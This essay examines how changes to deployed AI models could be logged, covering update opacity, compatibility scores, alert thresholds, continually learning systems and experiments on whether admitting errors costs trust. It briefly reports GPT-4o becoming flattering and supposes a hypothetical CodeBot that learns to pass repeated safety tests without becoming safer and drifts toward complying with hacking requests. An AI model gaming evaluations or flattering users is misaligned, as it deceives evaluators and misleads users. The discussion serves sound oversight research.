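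Open models are more like papers, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep running that version. Recreating the service people used would also require the host's system prompt, filters and settings.

For closed models, this makes the timing of a log entry much more important. A publisher that forgot a correction notice can add one ten years later, and readers who have the original and corrected PDFs can check it. A developer has to compare the old and new versions while it can still run both, as OpenAI did when it repeated its safety tests on three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. If it deletes the old weights first, it can later log the date of the change but can't measure the change.

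### Reading a change in the weights

If a journal correction changes a death rate in a table from 4 to 14 percent, a doctor can see that it matters. But a list of every changed weight in a model would contain billions of numbers, and readers couldn't tell from it which changes matter.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain why its current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. Experts often can't explain a single version's outputs either, but update opacity concerns the relation between two versions, so a tool that explains only the current one doesn't remove it.

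Knowing how the developer trained the new version doesn't remove the uncertainty about how it will behave. Small differences in the training data, or even in its order, can produce a model that behaves quite differently. A log entry that mentions "fresher data" may therefore be accurate and still give readers no way to predict the effect.

Hatherley, a philosopher who works on medical AI, gives the example of a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update to a diagnostic program and one after. The program suggests a different diagnosis for each. Updates can reduce accuracy for some patients, so the doctor can't tell whether this one corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one. Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a program, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and AI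 systems did much worse just after an update and recovered as the people got used to the new version.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that colleagues can ask a human expert for the reason, that people tend to defer too much to automated systems, and that one model can affect millions of decisions at once. The point about reasons needs some adjusting for chatbots, because a chatbot will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may be false.

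Developers can measure part of what changed with a *compatibility score*. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 920, so accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent. If the new version is right in only 855 of the original 900, C is 855/900, or 95 percent, and the new version gets 45 cases wrong that the old one got right. The same calculation works for refusals. Two versions of Heron 2 could each refuse 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests but fail on completely different ones, and a log with only the overall rate would not show the difference.

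Hatherley also considers "update cards", which would describe how each update changed a model's performance, limitations and biases. A changelog with test results would be much the same thing. Hatherley doubts that developers could keep the cards up to date for a model that changes every other day, or that general figures would help a doctor with a particular patient.

The second doubt is less serious for safety evaluations. The doctor needs to know why the answer changed, but someone reading a refusal rate mainly needs to know whether the rate has changed. A developer can find that out by running the same test on both versions, without understanding the weights. Update opacity still matters for behaviour that nobody tested. OpenAI's employees knew what changes they had made to GPT-4o in April 2025, but didn't foresee how flattering it would become.

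### When a changelog entry is too little

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that information about an update may not help users, for several reasons. The developer may never have recorded it, users may not have time to open the document that contains it, or they may read it and not understand what it means for their work. Announcing every update would make this worse because the important ones would be harder to notice.

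Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a program that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre, or keep them under observation. New software on the hospital's CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the maker retrains the program. The update improves overall accuracy a little and stays within the limits of the program's approval, but the program now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley think a "generic changelog entry" would be useless here. They want a short notice on the screen where doctors see the recommendation, with fuller records for managers and auditors.

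To decide which updates deserve a notice, they propose measuring several aspects of the system after each update and comparing the results with those from when it was first deployed. If m(t₀) is the original set of measurements and m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, the rule is:

If Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, tell users about the update.

Here Δ measures the distance between the two sets, for instance by adding up the differences, and ε is a threshold that the people responsible choose in advance. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92 and the share of patients over 75 whom the program recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance is 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so doctors get a notice. If the maker had measured only accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and doctors would get no notice.

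The rule therefore works only as well as the choice of measurements. It also measures change from the version first deployed, whereas someone relying on a published safety test would want change measured from the version the testers used.

The stroke example also shows why alerts can't replace a log. If a doctor sends a patient home and the patient gets worse, investigators will want to know which version produced the recommendation, even if the latest update was too small to trigger an alert.

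### Several current versions

A paper can exist as a preprint, a journal article and a PDF on the author's web page, but each copy stays the same, and the publisher treats one as official. An AI model can have several current versions, none of them official.

Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals that use the same diagnostic program. Each hospital's copy has continued training on data from local patients, so the two copies give different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day. Copies diverge like this only if they train on different data, or on the same data in a different order.

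Commercial chatbots usually vary for other reasons, such as the product or account type, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok did. Gradual releases also cause temporary variation. During the rollout of the flattering GPT-4o, two people could have asked ChatGPT the same question on the same evening and received answers from different models.

A log for models therefore needs details that a journal's log doesn't, such as which products and accounts each change affects and when the rollout starts and finishes. Even a complete entry may not be enough. Suppose a developer gives a new version to a random 10 percent of accounts for two weeks and announces this on the first day. An evaluator with one account has a 90 percent chance of testing the old version, while about one in ten of the hospital's staff are already using the new one. Neither the evaluator nor the staff can tell from the log which version they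 have. For that, the developer would have to label each answer with its version.

### Systems that learn during use

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. A model that kept learning from its users would have no fixed version to test.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request about hacking, and many of them are security professionals with a good reason to ask. CodeBot gradually learns to comply when people object. After six months it may refuse far less than it did in its safety test, even though nobody attacked it or decided at the company to make it more permissive.

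The article describes such a test as having a half-life. Repeating it regularly would help, but CodeBot might learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The developer could avoid that by testing a frozen copy, though the results would apply to the live system only as it was when copied.

Memory features leave a model's weights unchanged. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks up stored text. If that text causes a problem, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights. Stored memories are still part of the served configuration because they affect the answers, so an evaluator who opens a new account may get different results from someone whose account contains a year of personal details.

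The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that leading models did not yet learn from users in this way at scale, and expected it to take a while. If they start to, a list of dated changes will make little sense. Even a web page edited every hour has separate edits to list, but CodeBot would change slightly with each of millions of conversations. A useful log might instead give weekly results from a fixed set of tests. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it automatically when it reaches the limit.

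### How much an empty log is worth

Evaluations of ordinary models also have a kind of half-life, and a simple calculation shows what a log would add. Imagine a safety evaluation that is 26 weeks old, and assume that:

- each week there is a 5 percent chance of a change that would alter the result, whatever happened in earlier weeks;
- no later change restores the old result;
- the log includes 80 percent of these changes, and the ones it misses are random;
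- readers can recognise a relevant entry when they see one.

Without a log, the chance that the evaluation still describes the system is 0.95²⁶, or about 26 percent. It falls below half after 14 weeks.

With a log, a week can pass without an entry because nothing relevant changed (95 percent) or because a relevant change went unlogged (20 percent of 5 percent, or 1 percent). The chance of no entry is therefore 96 percent in a given week and 0.96²⁶, or about 35 percent, over 26 weeks. If the log is empty after 26 weeks, the chance that the evaluation still holds is (0.95/0.96)²⁶, or about 76 percent.

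A log would help readers judge which evaluations still hold, but it would not make lapsed ones valid again. Out of 1,000 such evaluations, about 264 would still be valid after 26 weeks with or without a log. The log would be empty for 346, which are the 264 valid ones and 82 that have lapsed without an entry, so finding it empty would raise a reader's confidence in an evaluation from 26 to 76 percent. For the other 654, almost twice as many, readers would find at least one entry and learn that the evaluation no longer holds.

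The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Weekly chance of a relevant change | Share of changes in the log | Still valid after 26 weeks | Log still empty | Still valid if the log is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 52% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 26% | 35% | 76% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% | 28% | 93% |
| 1% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 95% |

The 5 percent figure is invented but not outlandish. It amounts to between two and three relevant changes a year. OpenAI made major updates to GPT-4o more often than that, though not every update would alter every test result. Chauvin and colleagues found large shifts less often in their hourly tests.

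The 80 percent figure may be optimistic. Tests of output text detected changes at eight endpoints, and a public changelog explained only one of them. If all eight changes were relevant and the log had recorded only that one, an empty log would raise the chance from 26 percent to only 31 percent. Eight cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the changes may have been harmless. But readers need some idea of how much a log misses to judge how much an empty one should reassure them.

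The least realistic assumption is that the missing entries are random. Developers are more likely to leave out changes they consider minor or don't know about. If a developer logs every new set of weights but no changes to filters, an empty log is good evidence that the weights haven't changed, but no evidence that a test that depended on the filters is still valid.

The calculation also differs for papers because they rarely change. If 1 paper in 100 changed in its first ten years (another invented figure), a reader who assumed a ten-year-old paper was unchanged would be right 99 percent of the time without any log. A journal's log would mostly help readers find the few papers that had changed, whereas someone with a six-month-old evaluation of a chatbot should suspect, even without a log, that it no longer applies.

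### Does admitting an error cost trust?

A developer might reasonably worry that publishing all its changes and mistakes would drive users away. Researchers have run several experiments on how people react when a news outlet, scientist or company admits a problem, but none used an AI changelog.

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed. It included a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation post about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State, a story the broadcaster retracted in real life. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from the broadcaster, a post from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither.

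Among people who saw neither the outsider's post nor the retraction, 63.3 percent still believed the claim, compared with 53.2 percent of those who saw the post and 19.0 percent of those who saw the retraction. But the retraction also lowered trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, a small loss compared with the 0.86-point gain in the accuracy of people's beliefs, on a scale of the same length. People who saw the retraction before the outsider's post trusted the broadcaster no more than those who saw them in the opposite order.

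News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) quotes Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, who concluded that news organisations should correct their errors because "you're going to take the hit anyway" if someone else points them out. That is good advice if someone else is likely to notice. But the outsider's post lowered trust in the broadcaster by only 0.06 points, perhaps because it questioned the story without proving it false, and people who never heard about the error trusted the broadcaster most. A developer that changes a filter nobody is monitoring may expect the change to go unnoticed, and so expect to keep more trust by not disclosing it.

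Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 Americans. Some read that a health agency, a fringe news site or a sports blog had made a serious error about health and later retracted it or reversed its position. Others read an unrelated story about the Academy Awards. Trust fell in whichever source had made the error. Trust in its competitors didn't rise, and in several cases it fell too, so one AI company's admission could conceivably hurt its rivals. But no group read about an error that the source had refused to admit, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the retraction from the effect of the error.

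People seem to think better of scientists who admit mistakes. In five experiments with 2,420 people in total, participants read that another team had failed to reproduce a scientist's finding. The scientist either admitted being wrong, stood by the finding, or gave no comment. *Common*, a University of Houston article about the research, reports that people rated the scientist who admitted the error as more expert, honest and well-meaning. The benefit didn't clearly extend to trust in science as a whole.

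*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 288 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist who expressed doubts about an old finding, insisted that it was definitely right, or said nothing either way. Readers rated the psychologist's future work about as credible after doubts (4.28 on a six-point scale) as after no comment (4.24), but less credible after the insistence (3.63). In a separate part of the study, with 322 people, credibility averaged 4.31 when the psychologist promised to adopt better research practices, 3.76 when the psychologist was undecided and 3.46 when the psychologist refused.

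These findings are compatible. People usually respond better to an admission than a denial when they already know about a problem, but telling them about one they didn't know about slightly reduces their trust. Users already knew about GPT-4o's flattery when OpenAI published its post-mortem, whereas a changelog would more often tell people about changes they hadn't noticed.

### How far the findings apply to companies

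Research on companies gives some support for disclosing bad news before others do. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found in three experiments that bad news did less damage when the company disclosed it than when someone else did, but that the source made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosing a crisis early helped when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Readers of an AI company's release notes may well be aware of that intent, particularly when the notes describe every update as an improvement.

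Unlike a volunteer reading a short text for a dollar or two, a hospital choosing a model can ask for test results, negotiate a contract and compare several products over months. Most changelog entries would also describe changes rather than correct mistakes. An entry reading "new weights; refusal rate on our poison test unchanged at 97 percent" might well reassure people, but these experiments didn't test such entries.

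A developer also can't judge trust by counting its remaining users. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* describes research in which victims of a data breach reacted strongly at first, but after several months their attitudes were again like those of other users. Many seem to have stayed because leaving was difficult, not necessarily because they had regained confidence in the company. Someone who has built a product on one company's API may also find it difficult to leave.

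Companies may get little credit for being open when most of their competitors are not. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that manages its risks well but keeps quiet from one that doesn't manage them at all, and a company that discloses its risks may be criticized for it. The first AI developer to publish every change to its filters could face similar criticism, since its model would appear to change far more often than its competitors' models.

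Disclosure can also help without changing public opinion. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in those filings. It also cites a case in which AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public. A developer that has to publish a self-harm score with every update has a good reason to check the score before releasing the update.
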